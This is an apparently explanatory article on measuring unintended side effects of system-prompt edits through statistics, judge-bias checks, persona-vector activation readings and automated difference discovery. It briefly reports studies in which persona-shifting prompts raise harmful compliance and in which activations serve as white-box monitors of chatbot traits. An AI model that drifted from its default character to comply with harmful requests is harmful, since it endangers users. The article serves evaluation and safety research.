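Carefulness is the last trait to meet its threshold, so the tester reports the first three. Impatience narrowly misses its own threshold but is included because carefulness, which is further down the list, passes. Arrogance would have counted as significant without any correction. The tester would have reported only hostility under Bonferroni's method.

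The correction has to cover every trait the tester checked. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by adjusting for all comparisons, including those a user might prefer to leave out. It offers Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm's method, a slightly less strict relative of Bonferroni's. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made 20 comparisons to test whether various techniques made judge models more accurate. Five looked significant at first, but only three remained significant after Holm's correction. One of the two that didn't had an uncorrected p-value of 0.004.

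Averaging all the traits into one score would avoid the multiple-testing problem, but it can hide a shift in one trait. In a preliminary run with seven traits, Kaplan found that training a model on harmful medical advice changed the overall score by only −2.6 points, with an interval that included zero. But on questions about taking extra resources or influence, the same training lowered the share of acceptable answers by about 18 points.

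Kaplan then wrote new questions for that trait and measured a fall of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a trait because its first result was large, since luck probably contributed to that result. A tester can also write new questions for any trait the battery flags, and should trust the second estimate more than the first.

### Rare harms

Averages and p-values are of little use for something that almost never happens. If a chatbot produces no racial slurs in 3,000 answers, its true rate could be zero or 1 in 2,000. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent answers is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. When no slurs appear, dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates this upper bound, a shortcut called the rule of three.

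A failure rate of 0.1% can still be serious. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day and uses a slur in 0.1% of them would produce 1,000 answers with slurs every day.

By the same shortcut, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event even once. Showing that a prompt line has made such an event more common takes far more answers. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with 80% power would take about 235,000 answers from each version of the prompt.

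Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that ordinary test sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no harm. At half that rate the chance is 77%, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two rates. If the rate were 1%, 299 prompts would be enough to reduce the chance of a clean result to 5%.

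Targeted prompts make rare harms easier to find. Suppose the bluntness line leads to a slur in 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, but in 1 in 50 when the customer has just insulted the chatbot. About 150 insulting messages would then give a 95% chance of seeing a slur. A targeted prompt also needs to cause harm more often with an unsafe version of the chatbot's prompt than with a safe one. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a single failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts. If the attack works 90% of the time on both models, a failure gives no evidence about which one is being tested. Similarly, a message so provocative that both versions of the chatbot's prompt produce slurs can't be used to measure the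 line's effect.

Targeted messages are less realistic than ordinary ones. The 1-in-50 rate applies only when users insult the chatbot, so the developer can't convert it into a rate for the product without knowing how often customers do that. If they do so in 0.5% of conversations, and slurs never occur otherwise, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation will be wrong if the tester's insults are more extreme than anything real customers write. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary messages to estimate how often common problems occur, and targeted ones to compare the two prompts on rare problems.

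*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates rare risks from smaller tests. It measures the probability that each query will produce the harmful behavior, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet. Some queries that look safe turn out to have a small chance of failing. The method takes the ten highest probabilities, transforms them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line, and extends the line to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. In forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That accuracy is useful when a direct count would find no failures, but it is far too coarse to compare two similar prompts. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones.

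### When the test finds no shift

A small enough test will find almost nothing significant, so developers who read "not significant" as "no shift" may miss a real one. If carefulness falls by half a point and the confidence interval runs from −4.5 to +3.5, the data are compatible with both a substantial fall and a rise.

An equivalence test asks whether the shift is small enough not to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest shift they would accept, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With a margin of 3 points in either direction, four invented results would read as follows:

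| Change in carefulness (90% interval) | Clearly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (−1.8 to +0.8) | No | Yes |
| −0.5 (−4.5 to +3.5) | No | Not shown |
| −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.6) | Yes | Yes |
| −6.0 (−8.0 to −4.0) | Yes | No |

An ordinary significance test does not distinguish between the first two results, although only the first is good news. The third is a real shift that the developer has already decided to tolerate. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

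The tester needs to set the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise it is easy to choose one that the result satisfies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points because the gaps of interest between groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. For a prompt change, the margin should be based on the harm, such as how many extra careless answers customers would receive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin its data would satisfy, but uses it only as a bound on the effects the data can rule out. This bound is still worth reporting because readers can compare it with their own margin.

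Few people who claim equivalence state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and none gave one. Equal averages can also hide changes. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical overall scores, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With 12% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives 1,855 items, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. These figures assume a true difference of zero, 80% power, and a one-sided test, which can show only that the new prompt is not worse by more than the margin. That is often enough for a harmful trait such as hostility, where a decrease is not a concern. Ruling out a shift in either direction with the same power takes about 39% more items, or roughly 2,570 for the 2-point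 margin.

An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was 75% harmful, and it scored within 3 points of a model trained only on correct advice when it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. If a product sometimes skips reasoning to save time, the developer should test the prompt with and without reasoning.

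### Length and style as confounds

More test prompts reduce random error but don't correct a biased judge. If the judge rates short answers as careless, a bluntness instruction that shortens the answers will appear to reduce carefulness, and a large test will produce a narrow confidence interval around that biased estimate. Running the old prompt twice won't reveal the bias, because both sets of answers will be about the same length.

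*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between inputs that differ only in surface features that don't affect meaning. Soumik gave five judge models pairs of answers with essentially the same content, which a fair judge should call ties. The bias toward formatting was the share of pairs in which a judge chose the answer with headings, bullet points and bold type, minus the share in which it chose the one in plain prose. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A line such as "write in plain paragraphs" could therefore lower a chatbot's scores on many traits even if it changed only the formatting of the answers.

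The effect of length depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B preferred longer answers (+0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). The same bluntness line could therefore seem to harm quality under one judge and improve it under another. These results come from side-by-side comparisons, and the bias may differ when a judge scores one answer at a time, as in most trait batteries.

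Correlating answer length with the judge's scores is a quick check for length bias. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15, which suggests that length had little influence. But the correlations for individual tasks were positive for some models and negative for others, so a weak overall correlation can hide opposite patterns. A strong correlation would also be hard to interpret, because careful answers are often longer.

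The tester can get a clearer result by having a model shorten the old prompt's answers to the length of the new ones, keeping every fact and warning, and then scoring the original and shortened versions. Suppose carefulness falls by 8 points when the bluntness line is added, and shortening the old answers lowers their carefulness scores by 5. About 5 points of the fall would then come from the judge scoring shorter answers lower, and the other 3 might be a real loss of care.

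Adjusting the scores for length can remove real differences in quality. If the new answers are shorter because the chatbot has stopped warning customers that opening the box voids the refund, the lower score is correct and the missing warning is the side effect. When Soumik cut answers short so that they lost real content, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

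## Reading the shift from the model's activations

A judge model scores finished answers, so their length and style can affect its verdict. When a model's weights are available, a tester can also run the same customer message with and without the new line and compare the activations at the end of the input, before the model has written anything. This takes one pass through the model for each version, with no answer to generate or score. But each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token, and the tester has to work out which combination of them corresponds to hostility.

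### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that separates answers showing a trait from answers showing its opposite. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and several later papers restate it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used it to study when traits such as impoliteness first appear during training. For hostility, the recipe has five steps:

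1. Write contrasting system prompts. Some ask for hostility ("Treat the customer with contempt") and others for its opposite ("Treat the customer with warmth"). Using about five wordings of each keeps the result from depending on one phrase.
2. Ask the same questions under both kinds of prompt. Twenty questions and five wordings give 100 answers on each side.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the trait their prompt asked for.
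4. Pick a layer, average its activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, and then average over the answers on each side.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols:

v = average activation of hostile answers − average activation of friendly answers

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of what relates to the subject matter. The judge's filter matters because models don't always follow the prompts. If half the answers to the hostile prompts were friendly and the tester kept them, the difference between the averages would be about half as large, and noise would distort its direction more.

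Researchers usually check a vector by steering the model with it on neutral questions and seeing whether a judge finds the answers more hostile. A random direction of the same length serves as the control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took their vectors from layer 16 or 20 because earlier work had found that the middle and later layers were best for steering persona-related behavior.

A direction can fail this check and still be useful for detecting a trait, and detection is mainly what a tester needs if they only want to read the effect of a prompt edit. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B describe 406 fictional characters and give each one personality scores. They used regression to find the directions that matched the scores. These directions detected personality well, but steering with them had little influence on open-ended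 answers.

The subtraction also keeps any unintended difference between the two sets of answers. If the hostile answers are shorter as well as ruder, the vector partly represents shortness, which reintroduces the length bias from the previous section. A simple precaution is to compare the average length of each set and rewrite the contrasting prompts if the lengths differ much.

### Projecting a prompt edit

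The tester can now measure how far a set of activations lies along the hostility direction. For activations a and persona vector v, the projection is:

projection = (a · v) / length of v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the length of v keeps a longer vector from giving larger scores.

A toy model with only two activation values shows how this works. The hostility direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. At the last token of the input, the activations are (1, 2) under the old prompt and (2, 2.5) with the bluntness line:

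without the line: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

with the line: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.2

The projection rises by 1.0. This number has no natural unit, so the tester compares it with the changes that neutral lines produce. If those changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the bluntness line's effect is four standard deviations. If they average 0.4 with the same standard deviation, the bluntness line raises the projection by only 0.6 more than the average neutral line does, or 2.4 standard deviations.

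A shift of four standard deviations is weaker evidence when there are few neutral lines, because the standard deviation of 0.25 is then only a rough estimate. If the neutral shifts are normally distributed, the p-value is about 0.02 with five neutral lines and 0.001 with 20. With 24 traits to check, only the result with 20 lines would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Changes unrelated to the trait don't affect the projection. If an edit moved the toy activations from (1, 2) to (1.8, 1.4), it would change them almost as much as the bluntness line did, but the hostility projection would still be 2.2. Usama and Chang's count of altered layers would not distinguish this edit from the bluntness line, because it measures how much the activations change, regardless of direction.

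The same arithmetic can remove the target trait from the measurement. Suppose the direction for directness in the toy model is (1, 0). The tester subtracts the part of the hostility vector that lies along it, which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescales the result to (0, 1). The bluntness line now raises the projection from 2 to 2.5, a rise of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The tester must then remeasure the neutral lines along the new direction. Kocielnik and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to remove cues such as a preference for large numbers from their risk-taking directions. But if hostile people are usually blunt, the subtracted part may include some real hostility.

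Where in the text the tester reads the activations also matters. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three common options: the average over all tokens of the prompt, the average over the answer, and the final token of the prompt. For a one-line edit, the last token of the whole input is convenient because in a chat model it is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it is the same in both versions. If the tester instead reads the last token of the system prompt, and the new line is at the end of that prompt, the tester compares activations from two different words.

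Averaging over the whole input may also mix the user's traits with the chatbot's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers held Qwen 3 32B close to its default character while it wrote its replies. The readings during the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that the activations there represent the user more than the chatbot. An average that includes an angry customer's message could therefore make a polite chatbot look hostile.

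Both prompts have to be tested on the same messages. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected activations from 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B onto trait directions. Among conversations with users who had no assigned personality, topic alone explained 53–64% of the variation in these projections. A prompt could therefore appear more antagonistic just because it got more questions about politics. The model also mirrored users who were ironic or diplomatic, and an independent judge model's ratings of the text supported the shifts seen in the activations.

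*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a design that a tester could copy. The researchers wrote 40 neutral prompts that a user might send either to an assistant or to a character such as a talking dog. They ran each prompt with no system prompt and again with one assigning a character, then used the differences in the model's activations to define an axis between the assistant and the characters. They later measured shifts along this axis, compared them with the effects of random changes, and checked whether the shifts were consistent across the 40 prompts.

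### What the Neural Transparency study tested

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used projections to show people a chatbot's likely personality before they talked to it. They built vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for empathy, sociality, encouragement, humor, formality, toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts and 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. This gave 400 answers per trait, which GPT-4.1-mini filtered. They scored a new system prompt by projecting the activations at its final token onto each trait's vector.

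To test the scores, the researchers had Haiku write 25 more system prompts for each trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that the requested level explained. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humor, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
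| Hallucination | 0.34 |

For most traits, a prompt that asked for more of the trait got a higher score. The researchers suggest that hallucination did poorly because it is hard to produce on demand, and that refusals may have weakened the vectors for safety-related traits. The figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest average R² on the same prompts.

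The test compared the scores with what the prompts requested, not with how the chatbot behaved. A prompt that asks for toxicity at level 5 could get a high toxicity score even if the model answered politely. The prompts also described the trait they were meant to produce, so the study tested whether projections detect a target trait. An off-target shift is harder to detect because the changed instruction doesn't mention the trait.

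Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers suspected noise from averaging over more tokens, but this explanation is puzzling because they read each score at a single token. Whatever the cause, adding any line might weaken a prompt's scores simply by making the prompt longer. Testing neutral lines of the same length would show whether this happens.

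In the second part of the study, the researchers asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support and predict how strongly it would show each of 16 traits (the eight traits and their opposites). The researchers then compared these predictions with the projections. The toxic trait never registered in the projections, and participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. They expected more empathy, honesty and humor than the projections showed, and less sycophancy, formality and seriousness.

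This result gives limited support to the concern that people can't foresee the side effects of their prompts. The researchers scored participants' predictions against the projections, so where the two disagreed, the participants may sometimes have been right about the chatbot. The predictions also correlated with the projections on all 15 traits. Much of the error was in the level of the predictions, which depends on how the researchers converted two different scales to a common range. They acknowledge that this conversion may have made the predictions look too extreme.

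Forty-two of the participants saw a diagram of the projections before chatting. They didn't revise their prompts more often than the others, create chatbots with different traits, or feel better able to predict unintended behavior. But they trusted their chatbot more afterwards, with an average rating of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042). This was one of more than a dozen comparisons between the groups, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is slightly worrying, because the chatbots showed no measured improvement.

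A stronger test would compare the change in a reading with the change in behavior when a single instruction is added. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences in their paper *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a probe (a weighted sum of activations, much like a projection) to estimate how much the model prefers each task. They then added short instructions such as "you adore cheese". On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the changes in the probe's readings correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the models' choices.

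This shows that activations can track very closely how one line changes behavior. But the instruction targeted liking cheese, and the high correlation applies only to tasks about the subject it named. The probe was also built from the model's own choices, whereas a persona vector is built from answers to prompts that describe a trait. That difference could matter, because in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, directions built from trait descriptions, including one built with the persona-vector method, changed questionnaire answers but not behavior.

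### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait, while the Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved overall from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds this axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the model in each role the same 240 questions. A judge discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the others to get one vector per role. They also collected answers with no system prompt or with a plain instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is:

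axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

A high projection means the model is close to its default character. The trait directions nearest the Assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, while those at the other end included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic.

To test a prompt edit, the tester projects the activations onto this axis with and without the line. Lu and colleagues used activations from the model's answers, so a tester who uses the last input token would first need to check that this gives similar results. A large fall in the projection would suggest that the line has changed the model's character in general, even if no trait in the battery has shifted. The projection is therefore useful for testing the implied-persona hypothesis, which predicts such a change from some lines about tone.

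Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default predicts harmful answers. They gave the model a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second, pairing each of 2,750 opening turns with 440 different requests. The projection of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, about 15–27%.

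Much of the rest depended on which role the model was playing. *Angel* and *demon* lay about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A tester therefore can't judge from distance along the axis whether a new character is better or worse than the old one. Readings near the Assistant end are more informative, because those opening turns very rarely led to harmful answers. But the test covered only compliance with harmful requests, so a chatbot could stay close to its default character and still become careless.

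The axis also seems to have some causal influence on behavior. When Lu and colleagues kept the model's activations along it from dropping below a set level, harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's persona fell by nearly 60%, and scores on ability tests did not decline.

The conversation can also move the model. With no system prompt, the models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. If a line makes a chatbot more prone to drift, the effect may show only in conversations with distressed users, so the test messages should include some from such users.

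Some prompts are meant to create a character. A chatbot prompted to talk like a pirate already has a low projection, so the relevant measure is how far the new line moves the projection from its value under the old prompt. Moving the chatbot toward the default Assistant could itself be an unwanted side effect.

### When the vector is unreliable

A tester usually builds a persona vector from the model's default character and then uses it to look for changes in that character, but the vector may not fit the new character as well. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilt trait vectors while the model was playing various personas and found that they differed from the originals. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, depended on the persona, and so did how well the probes worked. A probe could therefore miss a side effect when the changed instruction has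 altered the character most.

The severity of this problem seems to depend on what the tester is measuring. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) retrained a probe that separates true from false statements on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to be a different persona. The new probes pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Truth may be unusually stable, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on who is speaking.

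Gilg and colleagues found that a preference probe transfers partly between personas. They gave the model an evil persona whose preferences were slightly opposed to the default Assistant's (correlation −0.15). A probe trained only on the Assistant still weakly predicted the evil persona's preferences (correlation 0.24). Steering with the preference direction on open-ended questions made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default Assistant was. The same change in a projection may therefore mean different things before and after the line changes the persona.

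The tester can check for this by building the vector twice, combining the contrasting prompts first with the old product prompt and then with the new one. If the bluntness line raises hostility by a similar amount along both vectors, the change of persona probably hasn't distorted the measurement. If the two results differ, the tester has to rely on the judged answers.

Some traits have no usable vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build vectors for 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write answers when "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there was nothing to contrast with the harmless answers. The researchers had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. The method also did not work for four other general traits in that model. This is a problem for safety testing because a well-trained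 model is least likely to produce examples of the traits a tester most wants to detect.

The usual check can't easily confirm that a trait's vector is right when the model already shows that trait strongly. Zeng, Emami and Choi found that all nine traits related to completing tasks, such as being collaborative or ethical, already scored high in both models, and steering raised them very little. A tester could instead steer in the opposite direction, which is also more relevant to whether a prompt edit has made the model less ethical.

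Building the vectors also takes computing power. An exhaustive search over layers and steering strengths took around 10 GPU-hours per trait, so a 24-trait battery would take about 240. Each later prompt edit requires only the short passes described above, so the initial computation matters less to a developer who edits the prompt every week.

Vectors for different traits can also overlap. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built eight vectors for styles of reasoning, such as planning and verifying. In the four models they tested, these amounted to only about two to four independent directions. When used to predict whether answers were correct, projections onto these vectors did not clearly outperform projections onto random directions.

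The implied-persona hypothesis predicts that related traits move together, but overlapping vectors can produce the same pattern. In the toy model, suppose the vector for impatience is (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the hostility vector. The bluntness line would raise impatience by 1.1 and hostility by 1.0. Both numbers mostly measure the same movement rather than two separate side effects. A tester should report how similar the vectors are before treating joint increases as evidence of an irritable persona.

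These methods all require the model's weights, so a developer who uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an API can't see the activations. They could run the prompt through an open model instead, but the results would only suggest which traits to test in the model they actually use. The companies that make the closed models can take these readings.

### Comparing directions by cosine similarity

A tester could try to predict the shift without editing the prompt by comparing vectors for the two traits. A low cosine similarity between the vectors for directness and hostility might suggest that asking for directness won't affect hostility. If that inference were reliable, a developer could check hundreds of pairs of traits in seconds.

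*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 67 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using steering instead of prompting. Each model had working directions for 47 to 52 of the behaviors. The researchers steered the model with each direction at five strengths, on prompts ranging from coding problems to borderline harmful requests. A judge scored the answers on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. The side effect of one behavior on another was the average slope of the second behavior's score as the steering for the first became stronger. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

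After correction for multiple testing, 33–50% of the pairs showed a side effect. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Around 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which explanation and initiative rose as conciseness fell, or the reverse. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

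Cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly. The ordinary version explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. One reason is that each pair of behaviors has a single similarity score, while the side effects often depend on which of the two is steered. Among pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

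As a safety check, developers sometimes compare a steering direction with the direction for refusing harmful requests and treat low similarity as reassuring. This check also failed when Ong and colleagues tested it, as they found no positive correlation between the similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

They then built a forecast that treats the two behaviors differently, using only answers the model had written without steering:

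1. For each behavior, fit a probe that estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering would be applied.
3. Pass the steering direction v for behavior A through the map, and take the dot product of the result with the probe r for behavior B.

predicted effect of A on B = (W v) · r

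The forecast uses A's steering direction and B's probe, so it can change when A and B are swapped. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it got the direction of the shift right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of the shift. Knowing which behaviors tend to shift regardless of what the researchers steer was a better way to find the largest effects.

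These numbers don't apply directly to a prompt edit. Steering pushes the activations in one fixed direction at every token, while a new line in the prompt gives the model more text to process, and its influence can vary from token to token. The two methods can also differ in strength. Bas and Novak found them about equally strong for personality traits, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that prompting was much stronger when the answers were equally coherent. On three models, steering with a simple difference of averages reached trait scores of about 29 to 35, while prompting reached 72 to 96.

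Results from fine-tuning are a second reason to distrust the shortcut. In an earlier version of their study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately for 24 traits and measured the direction in which each version's activations had moved on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, even for traits that behaved as opposites. Most of this similarity came from a shift that fine-tuning caused regardless of the trait. Even after the researchers removed that shared shift, the directions for opposite traits were no further apart than random pairs were. No comparable test exists for prompt edits, but a developer has little reason to assume that the shortcut would work better there.

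A tester who runs the edited prompt doesn't have to compare directions, but another result from Ong and colleagues suggests that the activation readings would still be imprecise. They also steered the models, measured how the activations changed, and applied the probes to that change, much as a tester would when reading the activations with and without a line of the prompt. The side effects estimated this way had rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.45 with the ones the judge found, while two halves of the judged data agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. If prompt edits behave similarly, activation readings can help a tester decide which traits deserve more test prompts, but a small reading is not enough reason to stop testing a trait.

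## Finding shifts that nobody thought to test for

A trait battery detects changes only in the traits it tests, so it can miss side effects that nobody anticipated. For *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues edited ten facts in a small Llama model. One edit made the model give Tirana, the capital of Albania, as a man's last home. The edited model began describing film actors as exiles, prisoners and other political figures, often with links to the Soviet Union or Albania.

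A tester can look for surprises like this by giving a language model the answers from before and after a change and asking how they differ. But the model will nearly always suggest a difference, even when there isn't a real one.

### Proposing a difference and testing it

Pope and colleagues wrote their method for comparing two versions of a model, but it also works for two versions of a prompt. For the bluntness line, the steps would be:

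1. Collect a large set of test prompts and sort them into contexts, which are groups of prompts on similar subjects. Software can group them by meaning.
2. Answer every prompt with and without the line, using the same settings.
3. Split the prompts in each context into two sets, one for proposing differences and one for checking them.
4. Show a strong model 20 pairs of answers from the first set and ask it to describe, in at most 100 words, how the two versions differ.
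5. Show a second model this description and an answer from the second set, without revealing which version wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old version. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers.
6. Keep the description if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.
7. Have a model summarize the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

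The fifth step produces an AUC, the chance that a random answer from the old version gets a higher rating than a random answer from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The second set of prompts is necessary because 20 pairs of answers contain many accidental patterns. Suppose the bluntness line has no effect, and the first model compares the answers on 100 unrelated features, such as whether they mention a deadline. For each feature, there is about a 2% chance that the new version will show more of it in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, so about two features will look like clear effects of the line. On new prompts, the new version should show more of each of these features in only about half the pairs. The two sets have to use different prompts, because two answers to the same prompt can be so alike that the check would partly repeat the original data.

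Untested suggestions are very often wrong. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had language models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The models doing the search relied on their own judgment, without a statistical test. When the researchers tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the discoveries were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for a statistical test reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries also fell by 36% on average. These experiments looked for patterns in one model rather than differences between two prompts, so the exact rates may differ for prompt comparisons.

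Some of that loss can be avoided by testing in rounds, as Madras and colleagues do in a method called DISCO. Each proposed pattern starts with an evidence score of 1. After each batch of new queries, the tester multiplies the score by a number that depends on the batch's p-value, for example:

multiplier = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a higher one shrinks it. The tester can drop weak hypotheses early and use the remaining queries on better ones. In the strictest version, the model that chooses what to test next receives only a rough category for each score and never the answers, so its hypotheses can't be tailored to those answers. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods that also limited false discoveries to 10%.

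### What the method found

Pope and colleagues applied their method to three changes to models, using three sets of test prompts. The table shows how many of the proposed differences passed the blinded test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about values and personality (135 proposed) | Sentences to complete (50 proposed) | Questions about misconceptions (15 proposed) |
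|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero result is reassuring about false positives because the test was not especially weak. Each proposal about the Harry Potter model got 400 blinded ratings, more than in any other experiment. The ten differences on sentence completion were small, with an average AUC of 0.59, but they were consistent with one another. The altered model more often left blanks or gave vague or wrong answers about real people and institutions. None of these descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so a tester who checked only what the model knew about the books would have missed the damage.

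The fact-editing result also shows the value of reading full answers. When the researchers used the same statements as a yes-or-no test, the model's chance of agreeing changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In its written answers, however, the model had started to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and it more often endorsed deception or dominance.

The researchers used prompt edits only in a preliminary test, not as one of the three changes. Before each test prompt, they placed a short paragraph telling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like someone with one of 36 characteristics, such as being narcissistic or believing in Hinduism. For each characteristic, they examined answers in the 35 contexts devoted to the others. The Hinduism instruction, for example, made the model discuss the Vedas when asked about same-sex attraction. On average, 34.6 of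 the 35 contexts produced a difference that passed the blinded test, and in 65% of contexts the description identified the added characteristic.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a change of prompt, but weaker evidence that it can find side effects, because the characteristic was exactly the one requested in the paragraph. "Answer like someone who is narcissistic" is also a much stronger instruction than most lines about tone. The other descriptions mostly covered related but less specific traits. Some of these could have been real side effects, but the experiment was not designed to identify them.

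A description can pass the blinded test even if part of it is false. Suppose the first model reports that the bluntness line makes answers "shorter, more direct and more hostile". The second model could tell the versions apart by length alone, so the description would pass even if hostility hadn't changed. The tester therefore has to test the claim about hostility separately.

The descriptions can also repeat the intended effect and miss the side effects, since the intended effect is usually the easiest difference to see. To reduce repetition, Pope and colleagues periodically tell the first model which themes it has already covered and ask for different ones. This made the descriptions slightly more varied, but fewer passed the blinded test. In one comparison on the fact-edited model, nine passed with this instruction and 18 without it. Someone testing a prompt line could list the target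 trait as already covered from the start.

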